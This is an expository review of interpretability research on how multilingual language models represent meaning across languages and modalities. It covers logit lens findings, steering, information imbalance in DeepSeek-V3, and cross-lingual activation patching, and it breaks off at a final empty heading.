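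$$p(\text{language} \mid h) \propto \sum_{w} p(\text{language} \mid w)\; p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

Suppose there were only two languages, and "write" made up 300 of every million tokens on English pages and 3 of every million on Chinese pages. "Write" would then count as 99 percent English, and a comma equally common in both would count as half English and half Chinese.

| Model | Main training language | Language the lens favours in the middle layers | Translations closer than mismatched pairs |
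|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English, even for Chinese text | yes |
| Llama-3 | English | English, even for Chinese text | yes |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text | yes |
| BLOOM | none | no clear language | yes |

The pattern was much the same in models with 70 billion parameters. In BLOOM, the top entries in the middle layers were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

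### Shared meaning or English?

A model can represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways without first translating its input into a main language, such as English, and translating back at the end. BLOOM represents translations similarly but shows no sign of a main language. Baichuan-2 shows that English has no special status and that the favoured language depends on the training text.

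The second claim has support from earlier and later work. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 artificial tasks in languages other than English, such as repeating or translating a single word. According to Wu and colleagues, the middle-layer activations were closer to English words than to words of the output language. Tezuka and Inoue, in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), describe Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues (2025) as observing that models often find an answer in English and then translate it. They also cite Zeng and colleagues, who propose a common format without explicitly calling it English. The claim reached a wider public through an MIT news article, *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), which describes an English-dominant model as one that "thinks" in English about Chinese text.

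The logit lens gives weaker evidence for this than it seems to. For two words, the ratio of their lens probabilities is

$$\frac{p_{\text{lens}}(\text{write}\mid h)}{p_{\text{lens}}(\text{写}\mid h)} = \exp\!\big((o_{\text{write}}-o_{\text{写}})\cdot h\big)$$

where $o_w$ is the row for word $w$ in the output table. The comparison therefore depends on a single direction in the activation, the difference between the two rows, out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3. If the two dot products are 6 and 5, "write" is already 2.7 times as probable. An activation could represent the idea of writing in a way that belongs to no language and still produce this result, provided that training on mostly English text had left the row for "write" better aligned with that idea than the row for 写. The same explanation would cover Baichuan-2, with the languages reversed, and BLOOM, where neither language would have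 an advantage.

Wu and colleagues use the same phrase, also with "thinks" in quotation marks. But they describe the common space more cautiously as "scaffolded" by the main language, meaning that one can partly interpret it through that language's words. This description fits their evidence better than the idea that the model translates everything into English first.

Distinctions that English doesn't usually make could help test whether the middle layers hold only English words or a richer representation that lies close to them. For example, Chinese has separate everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger brother (弟弟), while English usually has just "brother". If the middle layers held only English words, the model should often mix up elder and younger brothers in Chinese texts, which it shouldn't do if the representation were richer. The lens results can't settle this, because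 "brother" could be the top English word in both cases.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that models might carry biases from their main language into others, and Wu and colleagues added that an extreme reliance on one language could force the same ideology on all of them. Similar activations for translations would not be enough to cause this, since the common format could draw on every language.

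### Steering Spanish and Chinese text with English words

To test whether the models use the common format, Wu and colleagues changed a model's activations while it was writing. They subtracted the layer 17 activation for "Bad" from the one for "Good", multiplied the difference by 5, and added it to the layer 17 activations near the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. If English and Spanish share a format, adding this difference should make the Spanish continuation more positive, and subtracting it should make the continuation more negative. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and with 好 and 坏 in Chinese.

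They used 1,000 openings in each language and scored the continuations with a separate sentiment classifier. These are the average scores for Llama-3, where higher means more positive:

| Language of the text | Language of the steering words | Steered to negative | Not steered | Steered to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| Spanish | English | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.159 |
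| Chinese | Chinese | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.153 |
| Chinese | English | 0.161 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that English words steer about as well as words in the language of the text. That is a fair reading of the table, partly because neither steers very well. All four shifts with English words go in the intended direction, but the largest is 0.017, and the standard deviation of the scores across ten repetitions with different random seeds was 0.022 to 0.032. If the repetitions are independent, all four shifts are less than two standard errors from zero. Using Chinese words to steer Chinese text towards positive made it more negative.

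Llama-2 gave at least one clearer result. Using English words to steer Spanish text toward negative sentiment lowered its score from 0.144 to 0.097, well beyond the variation between repetitions, while using Spanish words left it almost unchanged at 0.143. This is some evidence that activations from English words affect text in other languages, but the Llama-3 figures alone would not establish it. Shifting the general mood of a text is also a less direct test than patching a single concept from one language into another.

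The interventions worked better between English words and other kinds of input. In 846 sums such as "4=1+3", Wu and colleagues added the difference between the activations for "two" and "three" at the plus sign to make the model write 2 instead of 3. At the best strength, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in more than 90 percent of cases. They take the final "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning, but the model could simply have completed the sum after reading its own "4=1+2". The switch from 3 to 2 is still good evidence that later layers can use a direction derived from English words when the answer is a numeral. In another test, they used the output rows for "start" and "end" to make Llama-2 write a Python function call with two arguments instead of one, which worked in up to 67 percent of 159 cases.

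### More languages, and the neurons that bring them together

Tezuka and Inoue extended the comparison to Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, each paired with English. They recorded Llama-3's activations at the last token of 1,000 parallel questions in each language, using the same model size as Wu and colleagues. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the languages formed separate groups in the first layers, moved closer together towards the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

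They also computed mutual nearest neighbours with $k=5$, and the overlap with English peaked in the middle layers for all four languages. This makes Wu and colleagues' peak in $\Delta$ less ambiguous. Tezuka and Inoue found that the activations for a single language spread over more directions in the middle layers than at either end, which suggests that unrelated sentences differ more there and that this causes some of the peak. But neighbour overlap depends mainly on which sentences are close together and much less on how large their common part is. Since it also peaks in the middle layers, the agreement between languages probably does increase there.

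They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. The MLP in each layer computes a sum of the form $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, in which each neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$, scaled by how active the neuron is ($\alpha_i$). Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron in the first 20 layers by how far it moved the running vector $x$ towards a central point $C$:

$$\text{score}_i = \operatorname{avg}\big[\cos(x+\alpha_i v_i,\,C)-\cos(x,\,C)\big]$$

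Here $C$ is the average of all the English activations and all those of the other language at that layer. Tezuka and Inoue then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, to zero and compared parallel with non-parallel sentences again. The difference in similarity between parallel and non-parallel sentences shrank sharply. Some of it remained for Dutch and Italian, which they attribute to those languages' closeness to English. Setting 1,000 random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect.

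Switching off the high-scoring neurons shrank the difference in similarity between matching and mismatched pairs, which suggests that the model depends on these neurons to place each sentence near its own translation. The way Tezuka and Inoue chose the neurons doesn't by itself explain this result. The central point is the same for every sentence, so a neuron could get a high score by moving all sentences in the same direction, which would make both matching and mismatched pairs more similar. The random neurons are a weak control, however, because high-scoring neurons may also have unusually large effects in general, and switching off any 1,000 influential neurons might disrupt the representation of meaning. A comparison with neurons of similar influence would be more convincing. The experiment also doesn't show that the common format is English, since Tezuka and Inoue took that idea from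 earlier work and used English as one half of every central point.

*A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2026) used the activations of multilingual models to predict responses in brain scans of speakers of 21 languages. Predictors fitted on some languages also worked for other languages. The correlations in the preprint were modest, about 0.22 for a new language and 0.23 within a language, and each language had only two or three participants. Still, the predictors could transfer only if both the models and the brains represented the languages in partly the same way.

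## Translated novels in DeepSeek-V3

Cosine similarity, CKA and neighbour overlap give the same result whichever language comes first, so they can show that a model's English and Italian activations are similar, but not that the English ones contain something the Italian ones lack. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2026) used a score that can change with the direction of comparison. They applied it to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models in most earlier comparisons of translations, and each of its activations contains 7,168 numbers. They then used the same score for photographs and captions.

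### A score with a direction

The score is information imbalance. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it as a way to decide which measurements in a dataset are worth keeping. For translations, it works as follows. Take an English sentence and find its nearest neighbour among the other English sentences. Then look at the Italian translations of those two sentences and ask how close the second is to the first. The answer is a rank: 1 if it is the closest of all the Italian sentences, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. Repeat this for every sentence and average the ranks:

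$$\mathrm{II}(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\operatorname{avg}_{i}\; r_i^{B}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, and $r_i^{B}$ is the rank in $B$ of the item closest to item $i$ in $A$. If neighbours in $A$ are unrelated to neighbours in $B$, the rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $N-1$, so the average rank is $N/2$ and the score is 1. If the nearest neighbour is always the same in both, the score is $2/N$, which is almost 0 for a thousand sentences. A low score therefore means that nearest neighbours in $A$ predict nearest neighbours in $B$ well.

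Suppose a model places five English sentences on a plane, where the first coordinate reflects the subject and the second reflects danger, but its Italian activations reflect only the subject.

| English sentence | Italian sentence | English point | Italian point |
|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea. | Versò il tè. | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The tea was poisoned. | Il tè era avvelenato. | (1, 9) | 1 |
| He drank the coffee. | Bevve il caffè. | (3, 0) | 3 |
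| The train was late. | Il treno era in ritardo. | (7, 0) | 7 |
| The bus was early. | L'autobus era in anticipo. | (8, 0) | 8 |

In English, the sentence nearest to the one about pouring tea is the coffee sentence, at a distance of 3. In Italian, the poison sentence is nearest and the coffee sentence has rank 2. The poison sentence has rank 4 in English, which is last.

| Sentence | Nearest in English | Its rank in Italian | Nearest in Italian | Its rank in English |
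|---|---|---|---|---|
| pouring | coffee | 2 | poison | 4 |
| poison | pouring | 1 | pouring | 1 |
| coffee | pouring | 2 | poison | 4 |
| train | bus | 1 | bus | 1 |
| bus | train | 1 | train | 1 |
| Average | | 1.4 | | 2.2 |

The imbalance from English to Italian is $2\times1.4/5 = 0.56$, and from Italian to English it is $2\times2.2/5 = 0.88$. With only five sentences the lowest possible value is 0.4, so 0.56 is fairly good and 0.88 is not much better than chance. Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 0.6 in both directions, because three of the five sentences keep their nearest neighbour. This measure doesn't distinguish between a nearest neighbour that drops to second place and one that drops to last.

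English predicts Italian better in this example because the English points capture a distinction that the Italian points don't. The distinction doesn't have to involve meaning. The scores would be the same if the second coordinate had recorded the number of commas. This is the sense in which the score supports Acevedo and colleagues' description of one representation as "more informative" than another.

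Glielmo and colleagues distinguish four cases. Two representations are equivalent if both scores are near 0 and independent if both are near 1. If one score is low and the other high, the first representation contains the second. If both scores are moderate and about equal, the representations share some information, but each also has information the other lacks. Equal scores therefore don't prove that two representations are equivalent.

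Different distributions of ranks can also produce the same score. Over 1,000 sentences, an imbalance of 0.2 means an average rank of 100. Most neighbours might rank around hundredth, or four fifths of the sentences might keep the same nearest neighbour while the neighbours of the rest are ranked at random.

### Six languages, layer by layer

Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from Opus Books, a collection of translated books, and compared English with Italian, Spanish, French, German, Dutch and Hungarian. Each sentence was between 40 and 80 tokens long. They removed the final punctuation so that most sentences would not end in the same token.

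Translations predicted each other best in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. The imbalance was high in the first layers, lowest a little past the middle of the network, and higher again towards the output. Acevedo and colleagues also computed CKA and neighbour overlap on the same English and Italian activations, and both were highest in the central layers. This agrees with what Tezuka and Inoue found for Llama-3 using neighbour overlap, although DeepSeek-V3 is about eighty times larger and Acevedo and colleagues used much longer sentences.

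As a control, Acevedo and colleagues scrambled the Spanish sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones. The imbalance was then close to 1 at every layer in both DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Unlike the chance level of CKA, this baseline doesn't depend on the width of the activations.

The control does not rule out that a model could be grouping sentences by novel, since sentences from the same novel share characters, places and style. Suppose 1,000 sentences came equally from ten novels, and a model only grouped them by novel in both languages. Each sentence's nearest English neighbour would come from the same novel, so that neighbour's Italian rank would be between 1 and 99, about 50 on average. The imbalance would be 0.1, which looks like excellent agreement about meaning. Scrambling all the sentences would still raise the imbalance to 1, but scrambling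 them only within each novel would leave it at 0.1, revealing the problem.

The results for the first layers are some evidence against this explanation. Characters' names are often the same in both languages, so they are available to the model from the start, yet prediction between languages is poor in those layers. Still, the middle layers could gather information about the novel from many small clues, and some of the agreement there may come from this.

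The Spanish, Dutch, German and French curves were very close to the Italian one. The Hungarian curve had the same shape, but prediction was worse. Hungarian is the only one of the six languages outside the Indo-European family, and it has the least text online, so this comparison can't show whether language family or the amount of online text explains the difference.

For English and Italian, Acevedo and colleagues also tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models had a lower imbalance, mainly in their inner layers, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest. They point out that this is expected under the Platonic representation hypothesis. The comparison among the Llama models is better evidence for an effect of size, because DeepSeek-V3 also differs from them in design and training text.

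### Averages and last tokens

In all these results, each sentence was represented by the average of the vectors for its last 20 tokens. Acevedo and colleagues also tried the last token's vector alone, and all 20 vectors joined into one long vector. The average gave the lowest imbalance. It also gave the highest neighbour overlap between English and Italian, about 0.4 at its best layer, compared with 0.2 for the joined vectors and 0.1 for the last token.

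The last token did especially badly at the last layer, where neighbour overlap was 0.03 and CKA was 0.06. This is probably because the model is about to predict the next token there. After a sentence without its final punctuation, the next token will often be a full stop or a comma, whatever the sentence was about.

The joined vectors contain all the information in the average and more, but measuring the distance between them means comparing two sentences position by position, the last token of one with the last token of the other, then the second-to-last tokens, and so on. "The butler had poisoned the tea" and "The tea had been poisoned by the butler" would be far apart on this measure, even if the model represented each word in much the same way in both. Averaging removes most of this dependence on position, which is also how Acevedo and colleagues explain its advantage.

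For the joined vectors, CKA was very high in the first layers, where information imbalance and neighbour overlap both showed little agreement. Acevedo and colleagues suspect an artefact of the number of dimensions, and the noise formula from the image experiments, $d/(n+d)$, supports this. Joining twenty vectors of 7,168 numbers gives 143,360 dimensions, so the formula gives a CKA of 0.98 for 3,000 unrelated sentences. Real activations vary in fewer directions than noise does, but a high CKA here is still very weak evidence of similarity without a shuffled control.

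Acevedo and colleagues conclude that information about meaning is spread across many tokens. Different tokens could hold different parts of the meaning, or many tokens could hold roughly the same content, each mixed with its own details that averaging cancels out. To investigate this, they measured how well the last token predicts earlier tokens of the same text. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token was uninformative about a token only five places back. Between about 60 and 90 percent of the way through the network, tokens predicted each other much better. These deeper layers therefore contain considerable repetition, and averaging probably helps partly by reducing noise.

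Averaging over tokens also helps when the other representation comes from an image model. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares language models with DinoV2, an image model from Meta. The average over a language model's generated tokens matched DinoV2 better than any single token did, under both CKA and neighbour overlap, and averaging more tokens improved the match. The advantage of averaging therefore extends beyond translated novels that models read to text they generate themselves.

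### Where English predicts better

Acevedo and colleagues expected English activations to be more informative than those for other languages, because English dominates the training text. English activations were more informative in some layers, but not all.

| Part of the network | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First few layers | the other language predicts English better | the other language predicts English better |
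| About a fifth of the way | English predicts slightly better | no such gap |
| Middle | equal | about equal |
| Late layers | English predicts clearly better | English predicts better |
| Last layer | English predicts better | about equal |

In DeepSeek-V3, the pattern was much the same for five languages. Prediction is best in the layers where the two directions are equal, which fits the idea that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that depends little on the language.

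In the middle layers, the activations for an Italian sentence and its English original predict each other equally well. This is mild evidence against the claim that models translate everything into English before working on it. If the Italian activations were a rough English translation with some detail missing, the English activations should predict them better than they predict the English ones. However, a very good internal translation would also make the predictions equally good.

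One possible cause of the gap in the late layers is the use of only the last 20 tokens of each sentence. Tokenizers often split other languages into more pieces than English. If an English sentence has 40 tokens and its Italian translation has 55, the last 20 tokens cover half of the English sentence but only a little over a third of the Italian one. This may not matter in the middle layers, where attention may already have spread the content widely enough, but it could matter again in the late layers, as the model shifts to predicting particular words. Averaging over the whole sentence in both languages could test this. The English sentences might also contain more than their translations, for example because a translator left something out. That seems less likely, because English should then also have had an advantage in the middle layers, where the model represents the content best.

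The model may also represent English in more detail than Italian when it prepares its output. To predict the next word well, it has to distinguish many kinds of sentence, and it has had more training at this in English. In a related result, Acevedo and colleagues found that tokens of the same text predicted each other better in English than in Italian in the deep layers, and better in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama. They suggest that such long-range connections between tokens could be a sign of good representations.

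Even when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama processed only English sentences, late layers predicted early layers much better than the reverse. Acevedo and colleagues conjecture that the last layers need both concrete information about words, as the first layers do, and the meaning that the central layers compute.

They suggest the tokenizer as a cause of the reversal in the first few layers but leave the question open. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) shows that tokenizers can have a large effect in this part of a network. It compares models whose tokenizers divide up the vocabulary differently, including one tokenizer built for 419 languages and one built for only 5. In layers 0 to 8, translations were much more similar with the 5-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, while in layers 9 to 15 similarity was high with both. This makes the tokenizer a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain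 why the reversal favours the other language over English.

The score also depends on which model is used to predict the other. When DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama read the same English text, their first layers predicted each other very well, presumably because both start from the same words. In the second half of the networks, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama far better than Llama predicted DeepSeek-V3. Acevedo and colleagues also compared Llama reading English with DeepSeek-V3 reading the Hungarian translation. Prediction was poor from the first layers and best from the central ones, so the central layers of two separately trained models represent a sentence and its translation somewhat similarly, even though the two languages are unrelated.

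### Languages with more text online

To find out why results were worse for some languages than others, Acevedo and colleagues used Alibaba's multilingual model Qwen3-8B to compare English with twelve languages. They added Latvian, Czech, Russian, Finnish, Turkish and Chinese to the original six, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. All twelve curves had similar shapes. Russian and Chinese have almost no tokens in common with English, so shared tokens can't be the general reason for the good prediction in the central layers.

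They then compared each language's lowest imbalance with its share of the world's websites. Languages with more websites had a lower imbalance, with a correlation of −0.86 over eleven languages (p = 0.0006). They left out the twelfth language, Chinese, as an outlier. With Chinese included, the correlation is −0.56 (p = 0.06).

There is a good argument for leaving Chinese out. The share of websites is a proxy for the amount of training text, and a Chinese company very probably trained its model on much more Chinese than that share suggests. Acevedo and colleagues also think the website figure for Chinese is unrealistically small. But they made this argument after seeing that Chinese didn't fit, and the other eleven figures are no better as measures of Qwen3's training text. That text could also contain more or less German or Turkish than their website shares suggest, though the mismatch would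 be less obvious.

The correlation of −0.86 is a reason to suspect that the amount of training text matters, and Acevedo and colleagues present it that way, but it doesn't show that more text causes better agreement. Language family could also play a part. Apart from Chinese, the languages outside the Indo-European family are Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish, and none of them has much text online. Acevedo and colleagues note that the curves for these three languages tend to be higher, but that three languages are too few for a conclusion about language families. The sentences also came from two collections, Opus Books and WMT17 (texts for a 2017 machine translation competition), so differences between the texts could account for some of the differences between languages.

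### Pairs of photographs

Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted into a thousand classes. The photographs in a pair show the same kind of thing, such as two different accordions, but differ in almost every pixel, which makes them a little like a sentence and its translation. The researchers put one photograph of each pair in the first set and the other in the second. The score tests whether the two accordions have the same neighbours, for instance whether both are close to the photographs of a harmonica. It doesn't directly test whether the accordions are near each other. Since the choice of set was arbitrary, the researchers averaged the scores for the two directions.

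In the image model DinoV2, the imbalance fell steadily from layer to layer, to about 0.35 at the last one. In image-gpt, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates a picture piece by piece much as a language model generates text, the imbalance reached its lowest value, about 0.65, at 42 percent of the network's depth, then rose to about 0.85 at the last layer. At these lowest values, a photograph's nearest neighbour in one set was on average around the 175th nearest of 999 in the other for DinoV2, and around the 325th for image-gpt.

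Acevedo and colleagues attribute the different shapes to training. Meta trained DinoV2 so that other programs could use its last layer to classify images or estimate depth, so that layer has to contain the useful information. Image-gpt has to end by predicting pixels, as a language model has to end by predicting words, and both have their best layers in the middle. This is a sensible explanation of why translations match best in the central layers of language models. But it rests on one image model of each kind, and the two differ in much more than their training objective.

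### Photographs and captions

Acevedo and colleagues took captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. They took DeepSeek-V3's activations for the captions at about 60 percent of its depth, where translations had matched well, and compared them with every layer of the image models. They also tested CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on captioned images.

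| Pair of models | Lowest imbalance, text to image | Lowest imbalance, image to text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DinoV2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and image-gpt | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| CLIP's two networks | about 0.30 | similar |

The last layer in DinoV2 and a layer about 40 percent of the way through image-gpt worked best, as they had for pairs of photographs. The size of DinoV2 made little difference. The large and base versions both reached 0.20, and the small version reached 0.25.

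DeepSeek-V3's representations of captions predicted DinoV2's representations of photographs better than the reverse, even though a photograph contains far more information than its caption. A caption such as "two men fixing a roof" leaves out the weather, the colour of the house and what the men are wearing. But the score depends on what the models represent, and DeepSeek-V3 has about two thousand times as many parameters as DinoV2. It may distinguish kinds of activity or social situation that DinoV2 represents only as similar arrangements of people and objects.

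DeepSeek-V3 and DinoV2 also matched better than CLIP's two networks, although nobody trained them to match. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the best agreement, and that size may matter more. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs a qualification. CLIP's training moves each photograph towards its own caption and away from other captions, which is positional similarity, while information imbalance measures whether photographs have the same neighbours as their captions do. CLIP can therefore be very good at finding the right caption for a photograph and still get a mediocre score here. CLIP's text network is also more than five thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison is weak evidence about what joint training would do for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

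Because two such different pairs both had imbalances between 0.2 and 0.3, Acevedo and colleagues ask whether this is close to a natural limit for images and text. One way to find out would be to compare two people's captions of the same photographs within DeepSeek-V3. People mention different things, so even one person's captions would not perfectly predict another's. If the imbalance between the two sets of captions were also about 0.2, the limit would come from the captions, but if it were much lower, image models would have room to improve.

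## Swapping a concept between languages in Llama 2

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model relies on the similarity between its representations of translations, which similarity scores like those for DeepSeek-V3 don't test. They copied activations from one word-translation prompt into another, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and checked which word the model produced and in which language.

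They wanted to decide between two hypotheses. Under the first, independence, the activation for the German word "Buch" (book) is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

$$z_{\text{Buch}} = z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{German}}$$

The concept and language parts lie in separate sets of directions, so either can change without the other. The French "livre" has the same concept part, BOOK, but a different language part. To translate, the model finds BOOK and then turns it into a word using a separate mechanism for each output language.

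Under the second hypothesis, entanglement, no such split exists. "Buch" and "livre" each have their own activations, and the model needs a separate mechanism for each pair of source and target languages. Translating among ten languages would then take 90 mechanisms, while independence would require only ten, one for each output language.

### Book and lemon

Each prompt gave five single-word translations as examples, then a sixth word for the model to translate. One prompt asked for the Italian for the German word "Buch" (book), which is "libro". Another asked for the Chinese for the French word "citron" (lemon), which is 柠檬. Both prompts ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token would begin the answer.

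Dumas and colleagues replaced the quotation mark's activation at one layer of the French–Chinese run with the one from the same layer of the German–Italian run. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts. To score an answer, they used a multilingual dictionary to list all the words for a concept in a language, then added up the probabilities of those words' first tokens.

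| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Source of the concept | Source of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | French–Chinese prompt | French–Chinese prompt |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon, Italian) | French–Chinese prompt | German–Italian prompt |
| 17–31 | libro (book, Italian) | German–Italian prompt | German–Italian prompt |

Patches in the first twelve layers made no difference, which suggests that the quotation mark didn't yet hold anything specific to the translation. As a check, Dumas and colleagues patched in quotation marks from prompts with random words in random languages, which have no right answer. These patches did no harm in the same layers either.

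From layer 12, the copied activation made the model answer in Italian, but the later layers still got the concept from "citron", which the patch hadn't changed. From about layer 17, the activation also contained the concept of a book. So the output language reached the last token before the concept did. The model could still have worked out the concept many layers earlier, at the token for "Buch".

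The answer "limone" shows that the language can change while the concept stays the same, which both hypotheses allow. Even an entangled model could produce this answer by receiving the instruction to write Italian and then using its French-to-Italian mechanism.

The Chinese word for book, 书, did not appear in this experiment. To get it, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the last token of "citron" with those at the last token of "Buch", from a chosen layer to the end of the network. The model then answered 书 if the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15. Starting later did not work because the activations at the quotation mark already contained the concept of a lemon. Again, entanglement could explain the result, because the model might have recognized a German word and used a German-to-Chinese mechanism.

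### Averaging a concept over five languages

The next experiment is the one that separates the hypotheses. Dumas and colleagues wrote five prompts for the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and the answer in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian or Korean. They averaged the word's activations over the five prompts and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt. If independence is true, the average is

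$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}}+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_{\text{BOOK}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}z_{\ell_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the input language of prompt $i$. The concept part is unchanged, while the language parts become a blend. Suppose that the concept part and the five language parts all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation for a single language then has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept part, and the average has a cosine of 0.91. Averaging makes the concept clearer.

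Now suppose the entanglement hypothesis is true and the five activations are unrelated vectors of equal length. Their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them. It wouldn't closely match the model's representation of any word, so translation should get worse.

Patching in the average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than patching in the German activation alone, again for patches starting in layers 0 to 15. Dumas and colleagues plot the increase without stating its size, but only the direction matters here, because the entanglement hypothesis predicts a decrease.

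Averaging usually removes noise, so the gain might not come from combining languages. To test this, they averaged over five German–Italian prompts with different examples but the same final word. This brought no gain, so averaging out noise between prompts doesn't explain the earlier one.

The noise could instead come from the words. The German "Schloss", for instance, can mean a castle or a lock, while the Spanish "castillo" doesn't mean a lock. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote among languages, in which the correct concept wins because the languages' errors differ. Averaging can remove this kind of noise only if the languages represent the concept in the same directions, so on this reading, noise removal is evidence for a shared representation.

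A bigger problem is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so one fifth of the average came from the activation for 书 itself. An entangled model might have copied the word from that part and treated the other four parts as noise.

### Leaving out the language of the answer

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment that mostly avoids this problem. The researchers used EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, and left English and both languages of the receiving prompt out of the average. For a French–English prompt, they averaged over 42 language pairs drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Cantonese, Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish. They also required the whole word to be correct, because a correct first token could begin the wrong word, such as "organizer" instead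 of "organ".

For most language pairs, the patched model's accuracy across 256 pairs of concepts was similar to or higher than in ordinary translation of the same concepts. The results for English and Russian answers are more convincing than those for Chinese, because the average used for Chinese answers still included Cantonese, in which many nouns are written the same way. An average containing no English activations could still make the model write the right English word, which is hard to explain if each concept is tied to its language.

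Körner and colleagues also patched in activations from prompts that only copied an English word. For answers in Chinese or Russian, these worked no better than an average that excluded English, and sometimes worse. This is some evidence against the idea that the shared format is essentially English, because the English activations should then have worked best.

Higher accuracy didn't always mean better translation. Native speakers who examined the answers found that some of the gain came from a change in which meaning the model chose. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. In ordinary translation the model sometimes wrote "avocado", but with the average patched in it wrote "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Patching also led the model to translate the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it into English. For the rarest concepts in French and Spanish, patching produced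 more wrong answers than ordinary translation.

The model can still produce the right word when activations from several other languages are averaged. This is enough to support the case for independence, whether or not averaging improves translation. The wrong answers were usually related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt", so the average often contained much of the concept even when it failed to produce the exact word.

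### Other models and written definitions

Dumas and colleagues found the same gain from averaging in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The middle stage of the first experiment, in which the model answers "limone", was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these three models process language and concept at closer to the same time. The gain from averaging therefore seems more general than the clear separation of stages in Llama 2. Others have since adapted the patching method to separately trained models, as in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026).

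Producing the right first token of a word is an easy test, so Dumas and colleagues also had models write definitions. Their prompts paired words with dictionary definitions and ended with a word for the model to define. They replaced that word's activations with the average activations for a different concept, then used a separate language model to score how close in meaning the model's definition was to dictionary definitions of the new concept.

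The definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when given the word normally, or better. None of the prompts averaged for the French definitions contained French, so the model couldn't have relied on a French activation. But the score mainly measures closeness in meaning, so a vague definition on the right topic might do well. The test shows that the model can use the average to write a whole sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the average preserves every detail of the concept.

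### Does the language come before the concept?

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite order in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024). They studied facts such as the capital of France, which have a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Paris). They copied the last token's activation from an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

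The patched activations carried the relation first, then the output language, then the answer. In one test, activations from the English prompt "France's capital is" were patched into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, this often produced "París", with the Spanish spelling, so the patch had carried over the relation but not the language. In another test, both prompts were about a capital, but the Spanish one was about Germany's. Patches just before the answer emerged could produce "Berlin", with the English spelling, so the activation already carried the language but not the answer.

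The two groups measured different things, though both describe their findings as conflicting. In the translation experiment, the task of translating a word corresponds to the relation in a factual prompt. Both prompts had the same task, so the experiment couldn't show when the task reached the last token. The concept BOOK is more like the answer in a factual prompt, and Fierro and colleagues also found that the language came before the answer. Both results therefore fit a single order, in which the last token receives the task first, then the output language, and finally the content.

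mT5, which has one network for reading the input and another for writing the output, doesn't follow this order. The relation and the language arrived in about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because the writing network can use the finished representation of the input at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect information in stages.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall a fact in an English-centred form and convert it to the target language in late layers. This could be compatible with the other results, because an instruction to answer in Spanish may reach the last token early but take effect only when the model turns the content into a word.

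### From words to sentences

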